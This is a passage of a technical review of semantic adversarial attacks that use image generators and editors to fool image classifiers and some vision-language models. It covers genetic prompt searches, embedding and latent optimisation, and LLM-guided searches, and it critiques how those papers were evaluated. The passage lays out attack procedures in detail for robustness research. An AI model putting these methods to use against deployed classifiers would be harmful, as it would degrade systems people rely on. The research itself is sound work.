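Words are discrete, so a search can't follow a gradient from "sunny" to "foggy". Commercial image generators such as Midjourney also give no access to their internals, so an attacker can't trace the classifier's score back to the prompt. The attacker is left with trial and error, and Zhu and colleagues put the price of one DALL·E 3 picture at $0.12. Their sentences have seven blanks. With eight options per blank, there would be about two million sentences for each animal, and testing each sentence with eight pictures would cost about $2 million per animal.

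### A sentence with seven blanks

Zhu and colleagues' animal sentence has blanks for the number of animals, their colour, appearance and gesture, the background, the weather and the viewing angle. The weather, for example, can be sunny, rainy, cloudy, snowy, windy, foggy, stormy or humid. The fixed part of the sentence names the animal and specifies that it should face forward and take up the main part of the scene. GPT-4 can write word lists for other subjects, using the animal lists as examples.

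The search gives each prompt $p$ a fitness score:

$$F(p)=\text{ASR}(p)+0.1\,\text{SEM}(p).$$

$\text{ASR}(p)$ is the attack success rate, the share of pictures made with prompt $p$ that the classifier gets wrong. $\text{SEM}(p)$ is the CLIP similarity between those pictures and a plain description such as "a photo of a cat", included so that the pictures still show a cat.

The example below shows one generation of the search with only three blanks and two starting prompts. The numbers are invented.

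| Prompt | Pictures the classifier gets wrong | CLIP similarity | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent: "a green cat is sitting on a sunny day" | 4 of 8 | 0.26 | 0.526 |
| Parent: "a white cat is stretching on a foggy day" | 2 of 8 | 0.28 | 0.278 |
| Child: "a green cat is stretching on a foggy day" | 7 of 8 | 0.24 | 0.899 |
| Child: "a white cat is sitting on a humid day" | 1 of 8 | 0.28 | 0.153 |

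The program first picks parents with probability proportional to their fitness. Here the green cat has a 65% chance at each draw and the white cat 35%. In the crossover step, the program fills each blank in a child with the word from one parent or the other. The first child gets its colour from the first parent and its other words from the second.

Mutation then gives each word a 1% chance of changing to another word of the same type. In the second child, "sunny" has become "humid". Even with all seven blanks, only about one child in 15 has a mutated word.

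Midjourney generates eight pictures for each child, and the program computes the new scores. The program again selects by weighted draw, so the first child has an 85% chance of being picked for the next generation and the second has a 15% chance. Weak prompts sometimes survive, which keeps some variety in the population.

Finally, the program takes the prompt with the lowest fitness and removes two of its words, chosen at random, such as "sitting" and "white", from the word lists. Because the choice is random, the program can also remove a useful word that happened to be in a low-fitness prompt. Even so, in a test that stopped once the success rate passed 70%, this shortcut reduced the number of queries from 201 to 127.

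### Results on ten animals

The full experiment used 20 prompts for each of ten animals and ran for eight generations. Zhu and colleagues attacked two versions of the classifier ResNet-101, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and one they had fine-tuned on a dataset of just the ten animals. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each version misclassified.

| How the prompts were chosen | ImageNet version | Ten-animal version |
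|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Random words | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6 | 31.5 |
| Genetic search | 84.7 | 85.7 |

Combinatorial testing, which covers the possible word combinations systematically, did barely better than random choice. The genetic search scored about 48 points higher than random choice on the ImageNet version and 56 points higher on the other.

Random words alone did much more damage than the plain snow edits in Liu and colleagues' ablation, which lowered classifiers' accuracy by at most 6 points. But a random sentence fills seven blanks at once and can describe a green sheep in glasses, while the snow edit changes only one thing about a real photograph.

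The ten-animal version is the better test because each of its errors confuses one animal with another. An ImageNet classifier can label a picture of a dog wearing glasses "sunglasses", which fairly describes part of the picture. The choice of classes had a large effect on the error rates for individual animals. With random words, the error rate for dogs was 76.5% on the ImageNet version and 12.7% on the ten-animal version, and for chickens it was 3.0% and 46.8%.

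Image generation is random, so a prompt could also have scored well by luck on its eight pictures. A reuse test suggests luck played a small part. Zhu and colleagues took 50 prompts they had optimised with Midjourney and generated 200 pictures from them with each of seven generators. ResNet-101 misclassified 93% of the Midjourney pictures and between 63% (DALL·E 3) and 90% (DreamShaper XL) of those from the other generators, so a weakness in one generator can't explain the errors.

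The pictures also transferred to other classifiers. Of 100 pictures made to fool a ResNet, eleven other networks each got 86% to 92% wrong. This is weaker evidence of a successful attack than it seems, because AlexNet, from 2012, failed on 86% of the pictures and an adversarially trained Swin-L, normally far more accurate, failed on 88%. Such different networks would probably fail at similar rates if many of the pictures no longer showed the animal clearly, although dense fog over a visible animal might have the same effect.

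### Green animals in clothes

One advantage of searching over words is that people can read the result. Zhu and colleagues counted the words in the prompts that produced 198 misclassified pictures, all of which came from prompts with a success rate above 87.5%.

| Blank | Most frequent words | Share of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "two" | 50.5% |
| Colour | "green" | 61.0% |
| Weather | "foggy" | 46.3% |
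| Weather | "humid" | 35.5% |
| Appearance | "wearing clothes" | 38.1% |
| Appearance | "wearing a pair of glasses" | 35.5% |
| Gesture | "stretching" | 53.3% |

With eight kinds of weather, each would appear about 12.5% of the time by chance, so "foggy" and "humid" are clearly overrepresented. But the prompts in a genetic search are related. If an early prompt succeeds because of its fog, its descendants also inherit its other words, including any that contributed nothing. "Two" might be frequent for this reason. Changing only "two" to "one" in the same prompts would show whether the word contributes to the attack.

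A follow-up test gives some support to the list as a whole. The researchers put frequent words into 12 new prompts, such as "an image of dog wearing clothes on a foggy day", and generated 48 pictures. ResNet-101 misclassified 72.9% of them, compared with 29.3% for random words. The same words also worked on a classifier that assigns people to racial groups. Its output differed from the prompt on 53.3% of pictures, compared with 25.0% for random words. The prompt is an unreliable label in this case, since viewers may also disagree about the race of a generated face.

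Some of these failures are plausible, since dogs wear coats, cats stretch, and horses stand in fog. As long as the animal is clearly visible, a classifier that misses it has a fault that could matter in real use.

Green is a harder case. A person would call a green dog a dog, so the classifier's answer is still an error. But green dogs are rare outside cartoons and coloured light, and an engineer might reasonably decide to ignore them. Combining words can also make the correct label unclear. For a green sheep in clothes and glasses, Midjourney could easily produce an upright cartoon character, and whether that counts as a sheep depends on what the classifier is for.

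An engineer can learn from a readable prompt which wording to avoid, but may not learn which visual feature caused the error. Humidity is invisible, for example, so when the prompt contains "humid", the classifier must be reacting to whatever Midjourney draws for the word, perhaps mist or wet fur.

### Photographs from Google

Zhu and colleagues then tested the frequent words without an image generator. They searched Google for phrases such as "A cat is stretching" and "A horse in a foggy day", and collected 50 real photographs. ResNet-101 misclassified 42% of them, compared with 14% of another 50 photographs that they found with random words from the lists.

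The difference, 21 errors against 7, is too large to put down to chance. It is the best evidence in the study that the words point to real weaknesses, because no generator could have redrawn the animals. However, the search phrases shown are the plausible ones, and they give no evidence on whether green matters.

The photographs may also differ in ways the words don't describe. A search for a horse in fog is likely to favour atmospheric pictures with a small, distant animal, and a stretching cat may hide its face. People might also find some of these hard to label. If volunteers had labelled the same 100 photographs, their error rates would show how much of the gap between 14% and 42% is due to the classifier.

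### What the CLIP term does

A search that optimizes only for misclassification can succeed by producing pictures that no longer show the intended animal. Zhu and colleagues tested this by running the search with and without the CLIP term. They stopped when the success rate passed 70% and collected 50 pictures from each version. Ten volunteers rated from 1 to 10 how much of the intended animal they could see. The average was 8.1 with the CLIP term and 3.3 without it.

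The second number matters more for interpreting attack results. Every prompt named the animal and asked for it to fill the main part of the scene, yet the search still found prompts that produced pictures showing little of it. A readable, harmless prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the picture matches it, and a high success rate can come largely from pictures that don't match their label.

The first number is evidence against the suspicion that the transfer results raise. But it is an average, and forty pictures with a clear animal and ten without one could also produce a score around 8. Like LANCE's raters, the volunteers knew which class to look for.

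The size of the CLIP term's effect is also odd, because the printed formula gives the term very little weight. CLIP similarities between pictures and matching descriptions vary within a narrow range. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, for instance, the averages for pictures of teachers, scientists and wine glasses all lie between 0.16 and 0.27. A drop of 0.1 in similarity would therefore be large, but it would lower a prompt's fitness by only 0.01, while one more misclassified picture out of eight raises fitness by 0.125.

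If two prompts both fool the classifier half the time, but one has a similarity of 0.28 and the other 0.18, their fitness scores are 0.528 and 0.518. Selection would then favour the prompt with the higher similarity by only 50.5% to 49.5%, which seems unlikely to lift a human rating from 3.3 to 8.1. The program may have used similarity on a larger scale than the formula suggests, or the two sets of 50 pictures may have differed partly by luck. Rerunning the search with several weights would be easy and would show how reliably it keeps the animal.

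### From a generator to an editor

The genetic search would need few changes to work with a text-guided editor. The template would become an instruction, such as "make the weather foggy and put a coat on the dog", and the program would apply each instruction to real photographs.

Using an editor would make the results easier to interpret. The attacker could start from photographs that the classifier gets right, so every new error would follow from the edit. Zhu and colleagues can't do this because each prompt generates a new animal, with no fog-free version of the picture. Volunteers could also compare the pictures before and after editing, and an LPIPS limit could rule out the most drastic changes.

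The attacker would need to prune the word lists for viewing angle and number, which would be of little use because InstructPix2Pix can't change the viewpoint and miscounts objects. The attacker would also have to decide how to measure an instruction's success rate. Applying the instruction to many photographs tests whether its wording fools the classifier in general, while applying it to one photograph many times with fresh noise tests whether some version of that edit does. In the second case, the noise may contribute more to the success than the wording.

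A search over instructions is practical on one GPU. Trying twenty instructions per generation, with eight edits each, for eight generations takes 1,280 edits. At the nine seconds per edit that Brooks and colleagues reported, that is a little over three hours.

### The search in a 2026 audit

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) reused the genetic search to test newer models. They replaced Midjourney with Z-Image, an open image generator, and kept the ten animals, the 20 prompts and the eight generations. The prompts fooled the target classifier more than 84% of the time, close to the original result. They then used 1,000 of the pictures, 100 per animal, as one of several hard test sets in an audit of 22 vision-language models.

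CLIP models classified only 38.25% of these pictures correctly. SigLIP2, a later family of models that also match images with text, was the most robust in nearly all of the audit's tests. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP often did worse than ordinary CLIP on the hard sets, as adversarially trained classifiers did under Instruct2Attack. The pictures also made the models worse at outlining objects and answering questions.

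CLIP's poor result is surprising because the search used CLIP to keep the animal visible. The search rewarded similarity to "a photo of a cat", and the audit classified the pictures by comparing them with descriptions in the same form. However, a picture can match "cat" fairly well and "squirrel" slightly better. The result also fits the suspicion that the CLIP term has too little weight to matter.

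Jia and colleagues compare the 38.25% with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which differ from the animal pictures in almost every respect. Plain Z-Image animals and animals from random prompts would have been better baselines, because they would have shown how much of the loss came from the search. The audit also reports no human check of the labels. SigLIP2's better results are some evidence that the animals are still recognisable, since no model could reliably name an animal that had disappeared, but they can't show how many of CLIP's errors are real.

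### Language models that propose the next attempt

Unlike a genetic algorithm, which doesn't use the meaning of its words, a language model could examine a failed attempt and suggest why it failed, and it isn't limited to a fixed list of words. LANCE already used a language model to write its caption changes, but in a single pass without feedback from the classifier. Three systems from 2025 and 2026 add that feedback, though none is quite an attack on a given photograph.

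*Blind Spot Navigation* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also uses a genetic search, but GPT-4o does the crossover and mutation by combining and varying whole picture descriptions. The image generator FLUX draws pictures from these descriptions, and the vision-language model under attack describes each picture. A scoring program then extracts the objects, attributes and relations from the model's description and compares them with those in the original prompt. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

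Across seven models, the average score fell by about 73% from its level on random descriptions. When GPT-4o was the target and the task was to describe the picture, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.22. It fell only to 0.38 with an adapted version of Zhu and colleagues' word search and to 0.33 with an adapted LANCE, so freer language did help. One run took 1,650 queries and 15 hours on eight GPUs.

The frequent concepts differed between models and included "cyberpunk" and "skyscraper" for LLaVA, "jellyfish" and "mermaid" for Qwen2-VL, and "monk" and "Zen Master" for GPT-4o. If a prompt describes a Zen master but the picture shows an old man in a robe, the scoring penalizes a model for accurately reporting an old man in a robe. Pan and colleagues had people rate how well 50 pictures matched their prompts. The average was 4.0 out of 5 early in the search and no lower near its end, so a growing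 mismatch probably doesn't explain most of the fall. But an overall rating can miss the small details that the scoring program counts.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probabilities that an image classifier returns. After each picture, the program turns the latest probability into a short text hint about whether the last change helped and how bold the next one should be. One language model suggests a change, a second rewrites the prompt, and FLUX draws the next picture. A run can last 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each.

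UNBOX searches for words that raise the probability of a class, which shows what the classifier associates with it. For a classifier of land birds and water birds, it found "branch" and "water", the well-known background shortcuts in that dataset. An attack would instead search for words that lower the probability of the correct class. The ablation suggests that such an attack would need a good record of earlier prompts. When the language models received only a hint about whether the last change had helped, the words UNBOX found had a similarity of 0.50 to the true class name. The similarity rose to 0.90 when the models also received a hint about how boldly to change the prompt and a record of the best prompts so far.

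The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* is the only one of the three that edits existing pictures, and it can also generate pictures from scratch. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revises its theory after each round of scores. Before the agent finishes, it has to predict which of 20 new pictures will score high and which low. If the predictions are poor, it starts another round, up to ten in total. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

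An attack needs only an instruction that works on one photograph, whereas the agent's explanation has to hold for pictures it hasn't tested. Some of its explanations also held for real photographs. The agent had found that the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and YOLOv8 gave real pedestrians an average score of 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. For wine glasses, CLIP's scores on real photographs were only 0.21 with the cue and 0.20 without it, compared with 0.27 and 0.21 on generated ones.

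An attack built on such an agent would need a way to check its successes. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) includes such a check for vision-language models, though it alters pictures through latent codes, not editing instructions. It filters out changes likely to affect the right answer. For each apparent failure, a judge model first checks whether the original answer still holds, without access to the tested model's output. It then checks whether that output is wrong.

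The judge confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures that remained after filtering, and people agreed with about nine in ten of those confirmations. In some of the rejected cases the right answer may have changed, and in others the model may have given a correct answer that wasn't on the list. A search that rewards wrong answers directly would probably produce a larger share of false successes.

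## What changes when the search leaves words for embeddings and latents?

Searching over embeddings or latents instead of words lets an attacker follow gradients, but the instruction is no longer readable. Anyone can tell that "a cat stretching on a foggy day" describes a cat, whereas a shifted embedding has no matching sentence, so people can judge it only by the picture it produces. When the search changes the embedding of the word that names the object, the picture often no longer shows that object. Attacks that keep the text fixed and change the latent can alter the picture much less, but then the text has little to do with why the classifier fails.

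### Points that no sentence reaches

Stable Diffusion's text encoder looks up each token (a word or word fragment) in a table of vectors called token embeddings, then computes the text embedding from the vectors it finds. Any sentence a user types becomes a sequence of vectors from that table. But the encoder accepts any vector, so a program can start with the one for "cat", adjust each number in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and end with a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

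Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, attack a classifier this way. Their method generates new pictures and doesn't edit photographs. It starts from a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat" and changes only the token embedding of "cat", from $e_k$ to $\hat{e}_k$, to minimise

$$L\big(F(G(z;\,e_{\text{text}})),\,y\big)+\lambda\,R(\hat{e}_k,e_k).$$

Here $G$ is the image generator, $z$ its starting noise, $F$ the classifier, and $e_{\text{text}}$ the encoder's output for the sentence containing the changed vector. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer $y$, $L$ is the cross-entropy for that class. If any wrong answer will do, $y$ is the true class and $L$ is the negative cross-entropy. The second term penalises distance from the original vector so that the picture still shows a cat. Lin and colleagues note that an attacker can often leave this term out when the search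 is short. Their search takes 20 steps, and at their settings each number in the vector moves by roughly 0.02 at most.

Lin and colleagues tested ten ImageNet classes with clear meanings, such as broccoli, forklift, hamster and lion, using 20 starting noises for each. ResNet-50 classified all 200 starting pictures correctly. In 43.5% of the runs, at least one of the run's 20 pictures fooled ResNet-50 while still showing the right object, as judged by the researchers. The first success took about ten steps on average. The same search succeeded in only 20% of runs when it moved the whole text embedding and in 10% when it moved the starting latent. They suspect that changes to the whole embedding are partly wasted on tokens that don't affect the object, and that the gradient weakens as it passes back through all the denoising steps to the latent.

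The class word works well as a target for the search because it tells the model what to draw. The source photograph in Instruct2Attack helps preserve the object, but SD-NAE relies on the class word alone to do this, and its search changes that word's embedding.

To show that small changes are safe, Lin and colleagues moved class embeddings by increasing amounts in a random direction, and the pictures still showed the right object after small moves. But the attack instead follows the gradient that changes the classifier's answer fastest, and drawing a different object is a very effective way to change that answer. The random moves would also have been a useful control for the attack's success rate. ResNet-50 misclassified up to one in ten of the ordinary generated pictures in these classes, so some runs would probably have succeeded without any gradient.

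The paper gives counts of spoiled pictures for one class, broccoli. Eight of 100 ordinary pictures (8%) and 24 of the 400 that the attack produced (6%) didn't look like normal broccoli, so the search did no extra damage for that class. Other researchers who ran SD-NAE on more classes found much more damage.

### The classifier fails, or the generator does

Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, explain why. An attack through the whole generator maximises

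$$L\big(M(f\circ f\circ\cdots\circ f(x_T))\big),$$

where $x_T$ is the starting noise, each $f$ is a denoising step and $M$ is the classifier. The gradient runs through two neural networks, and both can fail. A small change to the input can make the classifier misread a good picture, or it can make the generator draw the wrong picture, which the classifier then reads correctly. As with Instruct2Attack's objective, both outcomes raise $L$.

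Haque, Li and colleagues (2024) give examples of the second outcome in *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum*. When they ran SD-NAE, the prompt for a hamster produced a human, the prompt for a monarch butterfly produced a tiger, and the prompt for a fountain produced a forest. They also report that SD-NAE's "errors" with confidence above 90% came mainly from pictures distorted beyond recognition.

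Their own method, SD-MIAE, keeps the embedding search and adds a second phase that puts noise on the finished picture's pixels:

$$m\leftarrow\mu\,m+\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1},\qquad x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,\text{sign}(m).$$

The running sum $m$, called momentum, combines the current gradient with earlier ones so the noise keeps a steady direction. On 100 pictures from ten classes, ResNet-50 misclassified 4% without an attack, 44% after the embedding search and 79% after both phases. Haque and colleagues checked by hand that the counted pictures still resembled their class.

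The extra 35 points therefore come from pixel noise, which needs no text. The size of that noise is also unclear. The bound is $\epsilon=0.2$, and the algorithm clips pixels to a range of 0 to 1. On that scale, pixels could change by 51 out of 255, nearly 13 times the common 4/255, and such changes would be hard to call imperceptible. The paper finds that the object remains intact even at a bound of 1.0, so the program probably uses another scale.

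A targeted test is more informative about embeddings. Haque and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier chose one particular wrong class and the picture still showed the original one. SD-NAE succeeded in 0% of cases and SD-MIAE in 7%. The search often had to move the class embedding so far to reach the wrong class that the original object disappeared.

### A search for the generator's mistakes

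Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, wanted the failures that an attack on a classifier should avoid. Their system, SAGE, looks for inputs that make an image generator leave out the object in the prompt. It adds one invented token to "A photo of a cat", starts its embedding $\tau$ at zero and repeats

$$\tau\leftarrow\tau+r\,\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\tau L\big),\qquad L=-D\big(G(z,\tau)\big).$$

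$D$ is the combined score that several image recognition models give to "cat", $\alpha$ is the step size, and $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that helps the search get out of dead ends. Each number in $\tau$ must stay between −2.5 and 2.5. Apart from the random factor and the invented token, this is close to how someone would attack $D$.

The researchers therefore had the same problem in reverse, since many of the pictures they found did show the object and had only fooled $D$. In a test with 40 repetitions, people judged that just 32.5% of the apparent failures were the generator's. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues then added a classifier trained on outlines alone, which is less sensitive to texture and style, and the share rose to 77.5%. The same kind of search can evidently find failures in either model, and it mostly finds them in whichever is easier to fool.

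A fair number of SD-NAE's successes are probably real classifier errors, because its target is a single ResNet-50, which is easier to fool than SAGE's group of models. SD-NAE also makes much smaller changes to the embedding than SAGE does.

SAGE's invented tokens also show that limiting the distance between embeddings is a poor safeguard against changing the pictured object. Adding one of these tokens after "A photo of a cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a car every time. By CLIP's measure, the altered prompt was still more similar to the original (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546). SD-NAE's penalty $R$ relies on a similar assumption, that an embedding close to the original gives a picture of the same object.

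The optimised embeddings usually lie far from any real word. To produce readable prompts, SAGE has the language model LLaMA suggest words that could come next. It optimises an embedding while keeping it near one of these suggestions, adds the nearest word to the prompt and repeats, for up to ten words. Some of the resulting prompts are ordinary. When "fighting" replaced "and" in "A photo of a cat and fish", 97% of Stable Diffusion's pictures had no cat. An attacker who filled in a harmless verb and counted each missing "cat" label as a classifier error would wrongly record nearly all of these pictures as successes.

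### Nobody seems to have attacked an editor's instruction embedding

All embedding attacks so far generate images from scratch. No published attack appears to optimise the instruction embedding of InstructPix2Pix or a similar editor. Instruct2Attack is close, but it adjusts the guidance arrays and leaves the embedding unchanged.

The nearest case, Medghalchi's (2025) *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, is in medicine. It starts from a breast ultrasound image and optimises Stable Diffusion's text embedding to produce a very similar image that a classifier gets wrong. According to the paper, optimising only the first few diffusion steps is enough, which saves time and protects image quality. The text supplies clinical terms rather than an instruction to change something. The double condition is harder to check than with a husky, because it takes a radiologist to judge whether the altered image would still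 get the same diagnosis.

An attack on InstructPix2Pix's instruction embedding seems technically feasible. The embedding enters every denoising step, and Instruct2Attack already backpropagates the classifier's gradient through all of them. Conditioning on the photograph would also preserve the object better than SD-NAE's class word does. But InstructPix2Pix follows "turn it into a wolf" as readily as "make it in snow", so a search that starts from the snow instruction could drift towards the wolf one while the results table still listed the edit as "snow".

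*Instructing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Classifier-Guided Semantic Optimization* gives some reason to expect such drift. It applies the same kind of search to ordinary editing, using classifiers that recognise an attribute to guide the embedding until the image model makes the desired change, without a text prompt or retraining. The method depends on the picture actually gaining the attribute when the classifier's score rises. An attacker runs nearly the same optimisation but hopes that the picture's true class will stay the same.

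Applying the optimised embedding to other photographs could reveal the drift. If it turns every dog into a wolf, it is acting as an instruction to change the label. SAGE found embeddings of this kind, which made the generator draw the same object for many different prompts. If the embedding fools the classifier on one photograph and only adds snow to the others, the classifier is more likely to be at fault.

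### Keeping the text and moving the latent

Other attacks leave the text alone and push the latent while the picture takes shape. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, do this after each denoising step. Their program decodes the latent into a picture, computes the gradient $g_t$ that would make a chosen wrong class more likely, and adds a smoothed version of it:

$$v_t=\beta\,v_{t+1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t,\qquad z_{t-1}\leftarrow z_{t-1}+s\,v_t.$$

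Since $t$ counts down, $v_{t+1}$ comes from the previous step. With $\beta=0.5$, the latest gradient gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest. $s$ sets the strength of the push. If the user doesn't choose a wrong class, the program uses the class that the classifier already ranks second most likely.

VENOM also has a switch that stops the push as soon as the picture fools the classifier and restarts it if later denoising undoes the effect. If two complete attempts fail, the push stays on. With neither the switch nor momentum, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 98.8% of pictures with an FID of 36.1. Adding only the switch lowered the FID to 15.1, with a success rate of 98.9%. So most of the damage to the pictures came from pushing after the classifier was already fooled.

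The complete method fooled ResNet-50 on 99.18% of 2,330 generated pictures, but it transferred poorly to other classifiers. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues ran SD-NAE on the same classes for comparison. Each attack used only ResNet-50's gradients.

| Classifier | SD-NAE | VENOM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (attacked) | 55.15 | 99.18 |
| Inception-v3 | 57.33 | 50.39 |
| Vision Transformer | 50.86 | 34.98 |
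| MLP-Mixer | 61.51 | 50.80 |

SD-NAE fooled the network it attacked less often than it fooled two networks it had never used. That would be expected if many of its pictures no longer showed the right object, and Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues judge that nearly half were invalid. However, they were assessing a competing method and published no count by independent raters. A good part of VENOM's apparent transfer may be ordinary errors, because ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of the unattacked pictures in these classes.

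Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues also argue that other attacks transfer well because they produce invalid pictures, but their second experiment doesn't fully support this. In that experiment, VENOM inverted 1,000 real photographs into noise and then perturbed the latent. A version that accepted any wrong answer fooled the three unseen networks on 41% to 71% of the photographs, even though the researchers describe the results as almost identical to the originals. The version that aimed at one wrong class fooled them on only 17% to 46%. Accepting any wrong answer therefore helps transfer a lot, even when the content hardly changes.

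### A caption that holds the photograph in place

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, use text to preserve a photograph's meaning during the attack. A multimodal language model, LLaVA-NeXT, writes a detailed caption that guides both the inversion and the attack. They chose not to alter the text embedding because it carries so much of the picture's meaning. They also object that text is discrete, though that is an obstacle to searching over words, not embeddings.

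Their inversion stores the photograph more firmly than a single block of starting noise can. The program makes a series of increasingly noisy copies $x_1,\dots,x_T$, each with its own fresh noise, and then works out what extra noise each denoising step would need to get from one copy to the next:

$$z_t=\frac{x_{t-1}-\hat{\mu}_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_t$ is the model's prediction with the caption and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise for that step. Replaying the steps with these stored values returns the photograph. The attack keeps the caption and all the $z_t$ fixed and changes only the most noisy copy, $x_T$, by at most 0.1 per entry. Since tracing an exact gradient through this process takes too much memory, the program nudges $x_T$ in random directions and estimates the gradient from how the picture responds.

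SCA fooled ResNet-50 on 94.5% of 1,000 photographs when ResNet-50 was the surrogate, the model whose gradients the attacker uses. It transferred to other networks no better than ACA, an earlier attack on the latent. Over the nine unseen networks, SCA's success rate averaged 59.3% and ACA's averaged 59.5%. The paper reports averages of 62.55% for SCA and 59.49% for ACA, but only SCA's includes the result on the surrogate.

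SCA reaches this rate with a smaller change to the picture. Its pictures have an average LPIPS distance of 0.136 from the original photographs, compared with 0.597 for ACA, and it takes about 10 seconds per picture, compared with 125 for ACA. In one of ACA's failures, a woman sitting in a sled disappears. SCA preserves the scene much better but transfers no worse, which suggests that lost objects aren't the main source of ACA's transfer. The size of the LPIPS gap is doubtful, however, because Wang and Cullina report only 0.137 for ACA. The two papers probably ran ACA with different settings.

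Wang and Cullina's own attack uses no gradients, only whether the classifier's answers are right or wrong. It can redraw more of a photograph when it repeats a larger share of the denoising process. With that share capped at 30%, the attack succeeded on 5.6% of photographs, rising to 35.5% at a cap of 40%, 75.4% at 50% and 97.3% at 60%. Adjusting the noise to bring the picture closer to the original lowers the success rate by a few percentage points. In the main test, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 96.8% of photographs at an LPIPS of 0.144. An attacker without access to gradients can therefore still succeed, but has to let the model redraw much more of the picture before this adjustment.

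### Looking ahead to the finished picture

VENOM takes its gradients from partially denoised images. Early in denoising, the decoded latent is mostly noise, and a change that would fool the classifier then may be irrelevant to the final image. Hu and colleagues found that the best direction keeps shifting as the image takes shape, so later steps can undo earlier progress. Tracing the gradient through the whole denoising process would give the right direction, but would again risk the generator producing an image of the wrong thing.

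Their method, InSUR, takes a middle course. Before each update, it predicts the finished picture with a few very large denoising steps:

$$\begin{aligned}g(x_t)&=f_{\Delta T_1}\circ\cdots\circ f_{\Delta T_k}(x_t),\\ x_{t-\Delta T}&=f_{\Delta T}\Big(\arg\max_{x_t}L\big(M(g(x_t))\big)\Big).\end{aligned}$$

If the latent is at step 600 of 1,000, the program might jump to 300 and then to 0, which gives a rough but recognisable picture. It shows this picture to the classifier, traces the gradient back through the two jumps and adjusts the latent. Then it discards the picture, takes one ordinary denoising step and repeats the procedure. The number of jumps $k$ is between one and four. If the predicted picture already fools the classifier with high probability, the program ends the update early.

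A distance limit guards the content. From the point where the attack begins, InSUR runs the denoising twice, once with the adversarial updates and once without. At each step it clips the attacked latent so that it stays within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the unattacked one:

$$\big\|x_t^{\text{plain}}-x_t^{\text{attacked}}\big\|_2<\epsilon.$$

Both paths share the same noise and prompt up to that point, so the plain path shows what the generator would have produced without the attack. If that is a husky, the attacked path can only end at a picture near that husky. SD-NAE has no such reference picture, because its optional limit applies to the word's embedding rather than the picture.

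InSUR also applies the text guidance mainly to the middle of the picture, because prompts that name only an object tend to give dull backgrounds. At a tight distance limit of $\epsilon=2$, removing the text guidance from the edges raised the success rate from 48.3% to 52.3%, but at $\epsilon=4$ it made no difference.

The look-ahead matters more. In a test that counted a mistake only if the predicted label fell outside the object's broader category, such as "boat", the average success rate with a Vision Transformer as the surrogate was 43.3% without the look-ahead, 54.7% with one jump and 60.1% with up to four. The look-ahead also kept the pictures slightly closer to their unattacked versions. The gain is in transfer to other networks, since the attack fools its own surrogate almost every time with or without the look-ahead.

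### Three attacks with one surrogate

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on all 1,000 ImageNet labels, with six images per label and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They included MI-FGSM, the momentum-based pixel-noise method that SD-MIAE uses in its second phase.

| Attack | What it moves | Success (%) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Pixels | 41.5 | 0.201 |
| SD-NAE | The class word's embedding | 47.4 | 0.457 |
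| VENOM | The latent | 34.4 | 0.023 |
| InSUR | The latent, within a limit | 62.0 | 0.031 |

The success rates are averages over six networks, five of which were not used to make the attacks. That is why VENOM scores only 34.4% here, though it fooled ResNet-50 on 99% of pictures in its own paper. The rates count only pictures whose unattacked version the network classified correctly.

In this table, LPIPS measures the distance between an attacked picture and the one that the same generator makes from the same noise and prompt without the attack. No photograph is involved, so it doesn't show how realistic the picture is or how well it fits the prompt. SD-NAE's 0.457 is larger than the average distance between Instruct2Attack's ordinary edits and the photographs, which was 0.29. A change that large could produce a different hamster in a different cage, or replace the hamster with a human. At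 0.031, the two pictures are nearly the same, so a hamster is very unlikely to have become something else.

InSUR therefore provides the best evidence among these attacks that a high transfer rate can come from real classifier errors. If the transfer came mostly from redrawn objects, SD-NAE should be ahead, but InSUR beats it by about 15 points with less than a tenth of the LPIPS distance. InSUR also led when ConvNeXt replaced ResNet-50 as the surrogate, scoring 75.8% against 67.3% for SD-NAE and 44.6% for VENOM.

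InSUR's 62% success rate covers only the pictures that the networks classified correctly before the attack. The six networks classified 15.1% of the attacked pictures correctly on average. If the attack left 38% of the originally correct pictures correct, those can't have been much more than 40% of the total. The same calculation gives about 70% for SD-NAE. InSUR's more varied backgrounds probably caused errors even before the attack, and pictures that a network only just classifies correctly are easier to attack successfully. Scoring all the attacks on the same starting pictures would remove this difference.

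A small LPIPS distance also has a drawback for semantic attacks, because many of the changes may be too faint to describe. Hu and colleagues do point to visible changes in some of InSUR's pictures, such as fog around a castle or different light on a jellyfish. But the prompt named only the castle, and the search added the fog. An engineer can't read the cause of the failure from the prompt, as one could from Zhu and colleagues' word lists, and has to compare the two pictures and guess.

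### Makeup as a disguise

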